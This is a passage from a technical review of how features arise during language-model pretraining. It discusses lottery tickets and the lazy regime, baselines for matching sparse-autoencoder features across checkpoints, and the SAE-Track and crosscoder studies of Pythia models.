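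### The tangent space and the lazy regime

Ordinary training does not delete weights. It changes all of them a little at a time. If the total change Δθ is small enough, the network's output is close to

F(x) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · Δθ

Here f(x, θ₀) is the random network's output on input x, and ∇f is the gradient of that output, not of the loss. The functions F obtained by varying Δθ make up the tangent space at θ₀.

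These functions are linear in Δθ, but they can depend on x in complicated ways. If a neuron contributes a · ReLU(w · x) to the output, a small change to a adds a multiple of the neuron's current activation. A small change to w adds a linear function of x, but only on inputs for which the neuron was already active. A whole network has one such fixed function for every weight, and moving within the tangent space changes only their coefficients in the sum. A plural detector is reachable in this sense if some combination of these functions is large on plural nouns and small on everything else.

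In the lazy regime, the weights stay so close to θ₀ throughout training that the linear formula remains accurate. Researchers usually analyse this regime through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly a training step on one input affects the output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀)

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) explain in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide, fully connected networks, given suitable scaling of the weights and learning rate. For a squared-error loss, one can then calculate the trained network's output from a formula, without running the training.

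St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute the common claim that such networks learn no features because no individual neuron changes noticeably. They found that as the network gets wider, the change in each neuron's activation vanishes, but the combined size of all the changes does not. For example, if each of n neurons changes by 1/√n, the squared changes add up to 1 however large n is. A feature is usually a direction across many neurons, so it may still shift even if no single neuron changes noticeably.

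### Wentworth's argument for tangent-space tickets

Wentworth starts from a popular version of the conjecture, in which some subnetwork is already decent at the task at step 0 and training reinforces it while damping the rest. The case against it, as clarified in the comments, has three premises, and a fourth leads to the proposed replacement:

1. For training simply to pick out an existing dog detector, some neuron would have to respond reliably to dogs at step 0.
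2. A random network has no such neuron. The number of possible functions grows so much faster than the number of neurons that no realistic network could cover more than a tiny share of them. Very simple functions, such as edge detectors, may be exceptions.
3. Subnetworks exposed by pruning do not count, because pruning changes what their neurons compute. Before the other weights are gone, none of these neurons correlates much with dogs, so gradient descent has no reason to strengthen them.
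4. In large networks the weights barely move during training, so the linear approximation holds.

The tickets must therefore lie in the tangent space. On this view, training discards the functions that do not fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random.

A thought experiment supports the premise about pruning. Suppose every pair of neurons has several connections between them, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Deleting connections can then produce any total weight between any two neurons, and hence any circuit of that size. Wentworth thinks it would be wrong to say that the original network contained anything useful. The attention theorem describes much the same situation, with random numbers instead of powers of two.

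Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that networks are too small to contain dog detectors, pointing to subnetworks that already do reasonably well at initialisation. Wentworth replied that these subnetworks detect dogs only once they are disconnected from the rest of the network. That seems right to me for gradient descent, because the gradient at step 0 depends on what the intact network computes.

Abram Demski raised two objections. The first, to the counting argument, was that a network only slightly larger than a given circuit has an enormous number of subnetworks, enough to match the number of possible circuits. Demski granted that a circuit can be present without being easy for gradient descent to find. The second was that a detector need not be a single neuron. If a linear combination of neurons responds to dogs, gradient descent could easily find that too.

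The second objection matters more here because a feature is usually a direction, not a neuron. For language models, the independence of the random embeddings supports Wentworth's premise better than the counting argument does, because it also makes a direction for a concept like "animals" unlikely.

Demski also asked whether the tangent space implies that the random network contains a dog detector after all. If training never leaves that space and the trained network recognises dogs, then some combination of functions available at step 0 must recognise dogs. Wentworth answered that the combination is over all the network's parameters, not the neurons of one layer. Training can therefore reach such a detector even though it can't be read off anywhere in the random network.

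Filan objected to the conjecture itself. The original experiments show that a subnetwork can train well alone, but not that gradient descent finds this subnetwork when it trains the full network, where the same weights may end up with quite different values.

Vanessa Kosoy suggested a direct test of the tangent-space view: find the best function in the tangent space and compare it with the result of normal training. The commenter interstice replied that researchers had done this for infinitely wide networks, on problems that were not very hard, and that the linear versions usually did somewhat worse. Later work found larger gaps. Göring, London and colleagues report in *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* that neural networks sometimes outperform kernel methods by orders of magnitude because they adapt their hidden representations to the data.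 One co-author is Chris Mingard, whose earlier work Wentworth had cited in support of the linear picture.

### How far language models move from their initial weights

If pretraining were lazy, the weights would move only a tiny distance compared with their initial size, and the hidden states would barely change. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked both on GPT-style models with 124 million parameters. After 5,000 steps, both had moved substantially from their starting values. The models were trained without weight decay, which shrinks weights regardless of what the network learns, so weight decay can't explain the movement.

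They also trained models from the same initial weights on the same data with different optimisers, and compared the weights at equal loss. At a loss of 3.59, the cosine similarity between the Adam model and the others ranged from 0.53 down to 0.13. A cosine of 0.53 means an angle of about 58 degrees, so at least one of the two weight vectors must have rotated at least 29 degrees from the initial one. That requires a move of at least sin 29° ≈ 0.48 times the length of the initial vector. For a cosine of 0.13, the minimum is about two thirds of that length.

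Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, measured the movement of the attention matrices more directly, as

δ = ‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

Researchers first trained small GPT-2-style models on data such as piano music or artificial grammars, then on English, Dutch and Chinese text. During the language stage, the models that had benefited most from the artificial grammars and music moved by about 0.34, and models that started that stage from random weights moved further. Both movements are much larger than those in the lazy regime. Across the conditions, smaller movements went with larger improvements in loss, which suggests that attention has more to learn from random weights than from a structured starting point. But the correlation covers only a handful of conditions, and the lower loss did not reliably improve results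 on tests of grammar and comprehension.

*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) estimates how wide a simplified attention layer would have to be to behave lazily. The layer replaces a data matrix X with XXᵀX, which cubes the condition number of the data's similarity matrix (the ratio between its largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues). The estimated width grows with the sixth power of the original condition number, and exceeds 10^24 for MNIST and 10^29 for CIFAR-10.

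This result is less relevant to language models than its title suggests, because the layer has no softmax and attends across a whole training set of images, not across the tokens of a text. Minoza and colleagues extend the argument to trainable query, key and value matrices, but the widths still come from image data. The measurements on language models are better evidence, and they count against Wentworth's fourth premise at the sizes tested.

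The claim that training picks one of many perfect solutions also fits language models poorly, because it requires the model to have more adjustable weights than the data has constraints. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model trains on about 300 billion tokens, so a linear model with the same number of weights would have far too few to fit every prediction exactly.

### What each outcome requires

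Training can preserve or change a feature only if the feature is readable at step 0. Supermasks and strong tickets cannot show that training did either. For example, if a plural detector appears only after someone deletes nine tenths of the weights, the intact network did not encode it.

Selection has the weaker requirement that initial differences affect which candidate grows. These can be as small as a slight preference for plural nouns or a difference in the gradients that two neurons receive, and the intact network does not need a working detector. In small networks where researchers have tracked competing neurons, such differences determine which one grows. A winning ticket found by pruning the trained network does not by itself establish selection, because its mask already depends on the result of training.

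Formation is compatible with both exposure and reachability. Even if no measurement at step 0 could have singled out the neuron that becomes the plural detector, some mask might still have produced a plural detector from the same random weights, and another might have produced a verb detector. Strict lazy training would leave much less room for formation, because the initial gradients and the data would determine the final function through a known formula. Language models move too far from their initial weights for that formula to apply, so finding out whether a given feature formed or was selected requires experiments that follow it from step 0.

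## How to tell that two checkpoints hold the same feature

An SAE trained on activations from step 0 and another trained on activations from step 143,000 each produce a list of directions, and nothing links the entries in one list to those in the other. Before claiming that training kept, changed or created a feature, a researcher has to decide what makes two entries from different checkpoints the same feature.

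### Four criteria

Features in two checkpoints can be compared by activation pattern, direction, carrier or causal effect. Researchers compare activation patterns by running the same text through both checkpoints and correlating the activations across tokens, and they compare directions by cosine similarity. Two features have the same causal effect if removing each one from its own checkpoint's residual stream changes that checkpoint's predictions in the same way.

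Suppose the plural-noun direction turns by 60 degrees during training, and the later layers adjust their weights to follow it. The feature is still active on "dogs" and "houses", and removing it still makes "are" a less likely next word. But the cosine between the old and new directions is only 0.5. Someone comparing only directions would therefore call it a rather different feature, even though its activation pattern and causal effect match.

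A feature's activation pattern can also change during training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary entry that was active at step 0 on the token "firm" in any sense, including "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, its strongest activations were all on the business sense, as in "prestigious law firm".

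Causal effect is the hardest criterion for a step-0 feature to meet. The identity of the current token is readable at step 0 and has the same activation pattern after training, but its effect on the predictions differs. At step 0, the later layers multiply it by random weights, so removing it changes the predictions arbitrarily. In a trained model, removing it should change them in a way that reflects what usually follows that token.

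A feature's direction can be similar at every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and still differ greatly between distant ones. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so five such turns in the same plane can leave the direction roughly perpendicular to the original.

### How similar unrelated features look

The typical cosine of about 0.04 between random vectors in 768 dimensions is the wrong baseline for matching, because a researcher who looks for a feature's counterpart takes the best match in a whole dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a bound that gives the right one. The probability that a random vector in n dimensions has a cosine of at least t with a given direction is at most

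exp(−n t² / 2)

With N random vectors to choose from, the best match should therefore be near the value of t at which N times this bound equals 1:

t ≈ √(2 ln N / n)

Among 32,768 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine similarity with a given feature's direction is expected to be at most about 0.16. The chance that any of them reaches 0.7, a common threshold for a match, is below 10⁻⁷⁷.

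These figures assume that all directions are equally likely, which is not true of real activations. If both dictionaries' directions lay in a shared 50-dimensional subspace, a typical cosine would be 0.14 and the largest of 32,768 would exceed 0.5. Drawing the random vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations gives a fairer baseline. Korznikov and colleagues set up some of their random dictionaries this way.

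Comparing features by cosine also requires the two models to share axes. Two checkpoints of one run do, because training turned one into the other through small changes to the same weights. Runs with different weight seeds don't share axes, so researchers who compare them have to use activation patterns or causal effects, or rotate one space to fit the other before taking cosines.

### A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

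In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs at six checkpoints of a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters, from step 10 to step 988,240. They trained the SAEs on the output of the twelfth of 24 layers, and each dictionary had 32,768 entries, with 32 active at a time. For each entry, they collected up to 50 texts that activated it most. They classed the entry as English or Japanese if at least 90% of this material was in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

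They also sorted the first 100 entries at each checkpoint by hand. Some were active on a single token, some on words with the same meaning (such as "cat" in both languages), and some on related words such as "cat" and "dog". Others had no clear pattern.

Early in training, most entries were mixed and seemed to respond to random fragments. Single-token entries and entries for one language became more common towards the middle of training. Later, the share of mixed entries rose again, but these now had a meaning that spanned English and Japanese. One was active on phrases that define a term in either language.

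These counts show that a type of feature became more common, but not what happened to any particular feature, because Inaba and colleagues did not match entries across checkpoints. If 40 of the 100 entries were single-token features at one checkpoint and 40 at the next, they could be the same 40 features or 40 different ones. An entry's number doesn't identify the same feature at every checkpoint. Entry 9 at step 10,000 is active on the Japanese word for "equipment", but entry 9 at the last checkpoint is the one for definitions.

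The random-looking early entries are surprising, since Heap and colleagues found many readable single-token entries at step 0 in Pythia. The different models and SAEs may fully explain the discrepancy. Alternatively, the first training steps may temporarily make features harder to separate. Xu and colleagues saw this in one small GPT-2 model, where all activations became nearly parallel for a while early in training.

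*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) instead used a single dictionary, trained on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and applied to 24 earlier ones. The inputs were 26,074 exam questions, each represented by the activation at its last token. The dictionary had only 512 entries, with one active per question.

In the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active. The share then rose in jumps, fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%.

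A fixed dictionary links the checkpoints only by direction. It can't find features that disappeared before the end of training, and it can miss a feature that earlier had a different direction. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the temporary fall reflects either a reorganisation of the features or a slowdown in learning.

The low early figures are also ambiguous. This SAE always keeps its strongest entry, so every question activates something at every checkpoint. A low share of active concepts therefore means that the questions mostly activated the same few entries, which could happen if early activations shared a large component. The subject of a question might still have been readable from the rest of the activation.

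### Two dictionaries for the same checkpoint

Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and matching their entries is an unreliable way to compare features, because even two dictionaries for the same checkpoint don't match well. The matching can be done with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each entry of one dictionary with a different entry of the other to maximise total similarity.

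Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for the SAE's initial weights. They counted a dictionary entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same entry in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the 131,000 entries were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

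Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary was active on short strings of characters inside longer words.

If these two Pythia dictionaries had come from neighbouring checkpoints, it would have looked as if more than half of the features had vanished in between. We should therefore expect SAEs from different checkpoints to agree at most as much as separate SAEs from one checkpoint do, even if the network does not change. Paulo and Belrose found that separate SAEs from one checkpoint agree more after training the SAEs for longer, less with larger dictionaries, and more with ReLU than with TopK.

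Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what the unshared entries are. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each entry, the probability that another SAE contains an entry with a cosine of at least 0.7, which averaged about 0.75. Just over half of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable entries were rarer in text and often tracked spelling, for example words beginning with "Tro". Deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team deleted four times as many of them as it did stable entries.

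The unstable entries differed from seed to seed, but together they spanned much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with a toy case of 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lie in a single plane. Many different sets of directions can describe activity in that plane, and the seed affects which set the SAE learns. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

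A direction can therefore vanish from the dictionary between checkpoints while the network still encodes the same information. But it would be wrong to explain every unmatched entry this way. In GPT-2, the subspace of unstable entries has an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the full 768, so some of the agreement between seeds is expected by chance.

The same team then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries fell sharply and unstable entries dominated over a wide range of thresholds, though automated explanations could still score well. This may be because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 entries. If a random network has mostly single-token features, a dictionary can't hold them all, and different SAEs may represent different tokens or different mixtures. Relying on one dictionary is riskiest at step 0, because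 another SAE seed may yield a largely different list of features to follow.

### SAE-Track

Xu and colleagues avoid the matching step with SAE-Track. They train an SAE from scratch on step 0, use its weights to initialise an SAE for the next checkpoint, train that one briefly, and repeat. Entry 500 at each checkpoint is then the successor of entry 500 at the previous one.

Xu and colleagues' main example is layer 4 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They used every available checkpoint up to step 22,000 and every fifth one after that. They trained the SAE at step 0 on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and all later ones on 15 million each.

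The method assumes that activations change gradually, and a short theorem supports this. Let G be an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and L a limit on how fast a layer's activation x can change as the weights change. With learning rate η, a single training step then moves the activation by at most

‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖ ≤ η L G

The theorem applies to one step of plain gradient descent. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the guarantee between neighbouring checkpoints is a thousand times weaker. Pythia's optimiser also rescales the gradient, which plain gradient descent does not do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may depart from the assumption, and they treat the theorem as motivation. Even where the theorem holds, it limits only how far activations move, so the meaning of a dictionary entry could still change.

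Xu and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the first, single-token features are present from the start, while most other entries look like noise. In the second, features for broader concepts emerge, such as one that is active on both "authentication" and "getRole()". In the third, both kinds of feature stabilise.

They looked at 256 entries more closely and found three patterns of transformation:

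- *Maintaining:* an entry for a single token stays active on that token.
- *Shifting:* an entry moves from one token to another, or from a token to a broader concept.
- *Grouping:* a noisy entry gradually becomes specific to a token or concept.

Shifting is the hardest to interpret. If entry 500 is active on "century" at one checkpoint and on an unrelated token later, the network may have turned one feature into the other, or it may have encoded both tokens throughout while the SAE used its limited number of entries differently. Xu and colleagues say that strict tracking of the initial features isn't feasible, partly because SAE training selects from many possible features, and they describe SAE-Track as a tool for study.

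A second measurement depends less on the chain of dictionaries. For each entry of the final SAE, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most. They then went back to each earlier checkpoint and compared the network's own activations on those tokens:

M(t) = S_top(t) − S_random(t)

S_top is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the 25 activations at step t, and S_random is the same average for randomly chosen tokens. M was typically high from the start for single-token features, but it started lower and rose gradually for concepts.

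High starting values are expected because every occurrence of a token has the same embedding at step 0. This can also make a word-form feature look partly formed. If 10 of the contexts contain "utilizing" and 15 contain "utilized", 150 of the 300 pairs match identical tokens, which raises M before training has linked the two forms. The rise for broader concepts is better evidence that training brought their tokens together. It supports formation in a loose sense, but nobody used these measurements to test whether anything at step 0 predicted which concepts would emerge.

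Xu and colleagues also compared each entry's decoder vector with its final direction. The cosines were mostly low early in training, rose quickly in the middle and levelled off near the end. Directions often kept moving after the entry's meaning had settled, so matching entries by cosine alone would underestimate persistence. Results were broadly similar in Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, in four deeper layers, and in two GPT-2 models, apart from disruption in the small GPT-2, whose activations became nearly parallel.

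### Does an inherited dictionary create continuity?

An SAE that starts from the previous dictionary may stay close to it for reasons unrelated to the transformer. In a related case, other researchers matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results, but Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depended on the SAEs all having started from the same random seed.

There is also little data for training an SAE at each checkpoint. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens gave nearly the full reconstruction quality, but only 2% of entries met a strict matching criterion like Paulo and Belrose's. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. For ReLU SAEs, the type used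 in SAE-Track, the figures were 28% and 47%.

Ghosh and colleagues didn't start from an existing dictionary, so these percentages don't apply directly to SAE-Track, but they do weaken one of the checks on it. Xu and colleagues found that the last SAE in their chain is similar to one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint in loss, explained variance and number of active entries. Two SAEs can be similar on all three measures and still contain different features.

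An example from Ghosh and colleagues shows that entries at the same position in two dictionaries can represent different features. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same entry number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. In one of these pairs, the entry is active around the word "average" after 5 million tokens, but on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code after 500 million.

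Korznikov and colleagues observed this kind of inertia directly. After 5% of its training, one of their SAEs had an explained variance of 0.80 (its final value was 0.86), but most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions. The vectors had still not moved far after 10% of training, or 50 million tokens, which is over three times as much data as SAE-Track uses at most checkpoints.

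To test how much the learned directions matter, the team trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with parts of the dictionary fixed at random values. The probing score measures how accurately the single best dictionary entry identifies a concept, such as a text's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping entries changes one fact about a subject without changing others.

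| Constraint on the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder vectors kept within a cosine of 0.8 of random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated explanations scored 0.90 for the unconstrained SAE and 0.88 for the one with nearly fixed decoder vectors. Trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in about two thirds of the probing and editing comparisons, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result a little when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. But the baselines come close enough that a good explanation is weak evidence for a direction. A tracked entry could have a sensible explanation at every checkpoint mainly because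 its encoder keeps selecting some consistent group of tokens near its starting direction.

Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, support the same conclusion. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and realistic differences in how often features occur, three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 43%.

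Inertia is likely to inflate the continuity between neighbouring checkpoints and the number of entries that seem to keep their meaning. But it can't explain everything SAE-Track found. If inertia had frozen the dictionary, the decoder vectors would not have drifted as far as they did, and noisy entries would not have turned into concepts.

Xu and colleagues also ran the chain backwards, from the final SAE towards step 0, and got similar curves for M and for the drift. This makes it unlikely that early features had filled the dictionary and left no room for later ones. But each SAE in the backward chain also starts from the previous one's dictionary, so its features still tend to stay close to those it inherited, which now come from a later checkpoint. A stricter check would compare the forward and backward dictionaries at the same checkpoint. Crosscoders avoid the chain by fitting all checkpoints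 together.

### What a null comparison must include

Features can match, or fail to match, for reasons unrelated to the network's history, and tracking results need a baseline for each of these reasons. For matches by direction, the lower limit is the best match among an equal number of random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. The upper limit is the agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds on a single checkpoint. At step 0, estimating the upper limit takes several SAE seeds because the dictionaries of random networks are unstable.

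A chain of dictionaries needs another control, in which the SAE keeps training on the same checkpoint with as many tokens and restarts as in the real chain. Any drift in this control comes from the SAE, so only drift beyond that amount in the real chain can count as movement of the network's features.

Matching entries by activation pattern requires a comparison between runs with different initial weights. Every random transformer makes the current token readable, so an entry for "papers" at step 0 should match an entry for "papers" at the end of training even if the two come from different runs. The PolyPythias runs that change only the weight seed allow this comparison. Suppose 60% of the step-0 entries in one run have a counterpart with the same pattern at the end of that run, and 58% have one at the end of another run with the same data order. Nearly all of the apparent persistence would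 then come from the vocabulary and the architecture, and at most two percentage points from the first run's initial weights.

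## Initial and later features followed through language-model pretraining

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to many checkpoints, so features don't have to be matched across checkpoints afterwards. In Pythia models, some crosscoder features exist at step 0 and later weaken, while others start to grow around step 1,000. The later features look newly formed, but a crosscoder can miss a weak earlier version of a feature.

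### One dictionary for many checkpoints

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder to follow features through the layers of one model and to compare different models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted crosscoders to the checkpoints of a single training run.

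Running the same text through every checkpoint gives one activation vector a_t(x) for each token x and checkpoint t, always from the same layer. The crosscoder combines these vectors into a single list of feature activations:

f(x) = σ( Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b )

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_t. The crosscoder adds up what all the encoders produce, and the function σ sets weak entries to zero. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation from the shared list, using a separate decoder D_t for each:

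â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t

Training minimises

loss = Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω( f_i(x) ‖d_t,i‖ )

Here d_t,i is the column of D_t for feature i, and ‖d_t,i‖ is its length, the decoder norm. The product f_i(x) ‖d_t,i‖ is the length of the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction at checkpoint t. Lindsey and colleagues penalise this length directly, while Ge and colleagues use the function Ω, which levels off when the length is large. If the penalty covered only the activations, training could make it negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

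Because the checkpoints share feature activations, a feature's strength can differ between them mainly through its decoder norms. If nothing in the step-0 activations correlates with feature i, any nonzero vector d_0,i would make the reconstruction worse and add to the penalty, so training pushes it towards zero.

In a made-up example, one feature is for the token "papers" and another is for plural nouns. On an occurrence of "papers", their shared activations are 3 and 2.

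| Checkpoint | Decoder norm, "papers" | Length added | Decoder norm, plural nouns | Length added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Step 128 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Step 2,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Step 143,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The plural feature has an activation of 2 even when the crosscoder reconstructs step 0, because the encoders of the later checkpoints supply it. Whether the step-0 network distinguished plurals should therefore be judged from the feature's decoder norm at step 0, which is 0.02, and not from this activation.

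A feature can change direction and keep its entry, but if its activation pattern changes a lot, the crosscoder needs a new one.

### Features that fade and features that appear

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 entries for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. They used 800 million tokens and 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as separate SAEs did.

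Most features follow one of two patterns. Initial features have substantial decoder norms at step 0. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline gradually. Emergent features have norms near zero until about step 1,000, then grow, some abruptly and others slowly, and peak at various times. The step at which they start growing is approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

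In layers 0 and 1 of the small model, most features were initial. This fits what random transformers contain, since their first layers stay closest to the token embeddings. The middle layers mostly resembled layer 6, where initial and later features were both common.

A feature's decoder norm can fall without the network erasing the feature, because Ge and colleagues scale the activations to the same average length at every checkpoint. The norm therefore measures the feature's share of the activation, which would shrink if the feature kept its absolute size while new features grew. This scaling mattered in a GPT-2 model, where the initial features peaked after step 0 because the position vectors started out longer than the word embeddings and took up most of the activation.

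The timing was similar in two more Pythia-160M runs with different seeds, with another text collection, and with only 16 checkpoints. These comparisons cover the overall shape of the curves, not whether the same features appeared in each run.

Ge and colleagues also counted the checkpoints at which each emergent feature had a norm above 0.3, and for most features this was more than 60% of checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so if the percentage refers to all 32, most emergent features lasted for nearly all of those 21. The counts cover only emergent features, so they don't measure what share of the initial features persisted.

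Some features seem to appear or disappear during training only because the dictionary splits one concept into several entries. Three entries in the largest crosscoder were active on long passages of repeated text, but during separate periods of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more entries, even though each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one of them. Ge and colleagues think that the activation pattern changed slightly over time, enough to justify separate entries. They describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to frequently active features. Entries specific to one checkpoint may also be harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared two models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* and found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active more often and to mix several meanings.

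More complex features tended to appear later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a theme that unites many contexts). The correlation between rating and peak time was 0.309, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing. Simple rules for identifying particular types of feature showed a clearer order in the large model. Features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which are active on repeated sequences, and features for specific contexts appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

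### Which features the network uses for verb agreement

Ge and colleagues tested whether crosscoder features affect predictions, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". The network has to choose a plural verb although "desk" is singular. For each feature, they estimated how much its activation contributed to the preference for the correct verb:

contribution ≈ [f_i(x) − f_i(x̃)] · ∂m/∂f_i

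Here x̃ is the same sentence with the subject's number switched, and m is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. The gradient was averaged over ten points between the two activations, because a gradient at a single point can be misleading.

They then removed either the features that contributed most or all the others. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of the top features was enough to destroy the network's performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. Random features had much less effect. On a harder task, which was to work out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, removing the top features seriously damaged performance, but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it.

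Two of the most important features for verb agreement were active on plural nouns, and one of these specialised in plural subjects. They appeared before the features for phrases such as "near the desk". One later feature marked both these phrases and compound subjects, and two others marked where the phrases end. Each of these three later features was the largest contributor at a different stage of training, so the network changed how it solved the task. The plural detector used as an example throughout this report therefore has real, emergent counterparts in the 160-million-parameter model.

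### Word statistics first

The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, although few new features appear in the middle layers. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other. To measure this, they compared the model's predictions P with the frequencies Q in ten million tokens of text:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

This quantity, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, fell quickly to low values both for single-token frequencies and for the frequencies of the next token given the current one. By then, the training loss was close to that of a model that predicts from these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues call this a statistical learning phase, followed by a feature learning phase in which the loss falls further as sparse features form.

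The initial features make this order plausible. Predicting the next token from pair frequencies requires only the identity of the current token, which a random transformer already encodes, so training can fit the output to that information without first building a feature for plural nouns. But the match in timing doesn't prove that the network had to learn the frequencies before it could form other features.

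Ge and colleagues also estimated how much of the activation space the features occupy. For each feature at a checkpoint, they calculated

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j ( d̂_i · d_j )²

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and two equally long features in the same direction score 1/2 each. The total fell early in training and then rose to about 70% of the 768 available dimensions in the largest crosscoder. They think that training compresses the initial features to make room for new ones. The total was much lower for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, probably because its dictionary was too small, so the absolute level means less than the fall and rise.

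### Did the directions turn at step 1,000?

Ge and colleagues report that most features change direction sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after are nearly perpendicular. They call this a universal turning point, but they measured only emergent features, whose norms are close to zero before step 1,000. Such features may not have a meaningful early direction.

Part of the early direction may be left over from training the crosscoder. Its activation rule computes one value z_i for all checkpoints, but feature i contributes at checkpoint t only if

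z_i ‖d_t,i‖ > θ_i

where θ_i is a learned threshold. If the decoder norm is small, the feature rarely passes the threshold, and its decoder vector gets little training signal. Ge and colleagues chose this rule to keep features from becoming permanently inactive at a checkpoint, and acknowledge that features which are truly inactive keep small positive norms. The direction of such a vector need not correspond to anything in the network.

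Even if the vector fits the activations, it may only be an average of unrelated embeddings. Suppose a plural feature is active on 100 equally common nouns. At step 0 their embeddings are independent random vectors, and the average of 100 such vectors is about a tenth as long as one of them. Its direction depends on which random vectors the nouns were given. Once training gives plural nouns a common component, there is no reason to expect that component to point the same way as the earlier average. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the reported angle is what we would expect if the feature had no real direction before step 1,000.

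The measurement has a further problem if it did not correct for length. Ge and colleagues describe it as the projection of one decoder vector onto another, and the projection of a very short vector is small whatever its angle. A convincing test would use initial features, which have substantial norms before and after step 1,000.

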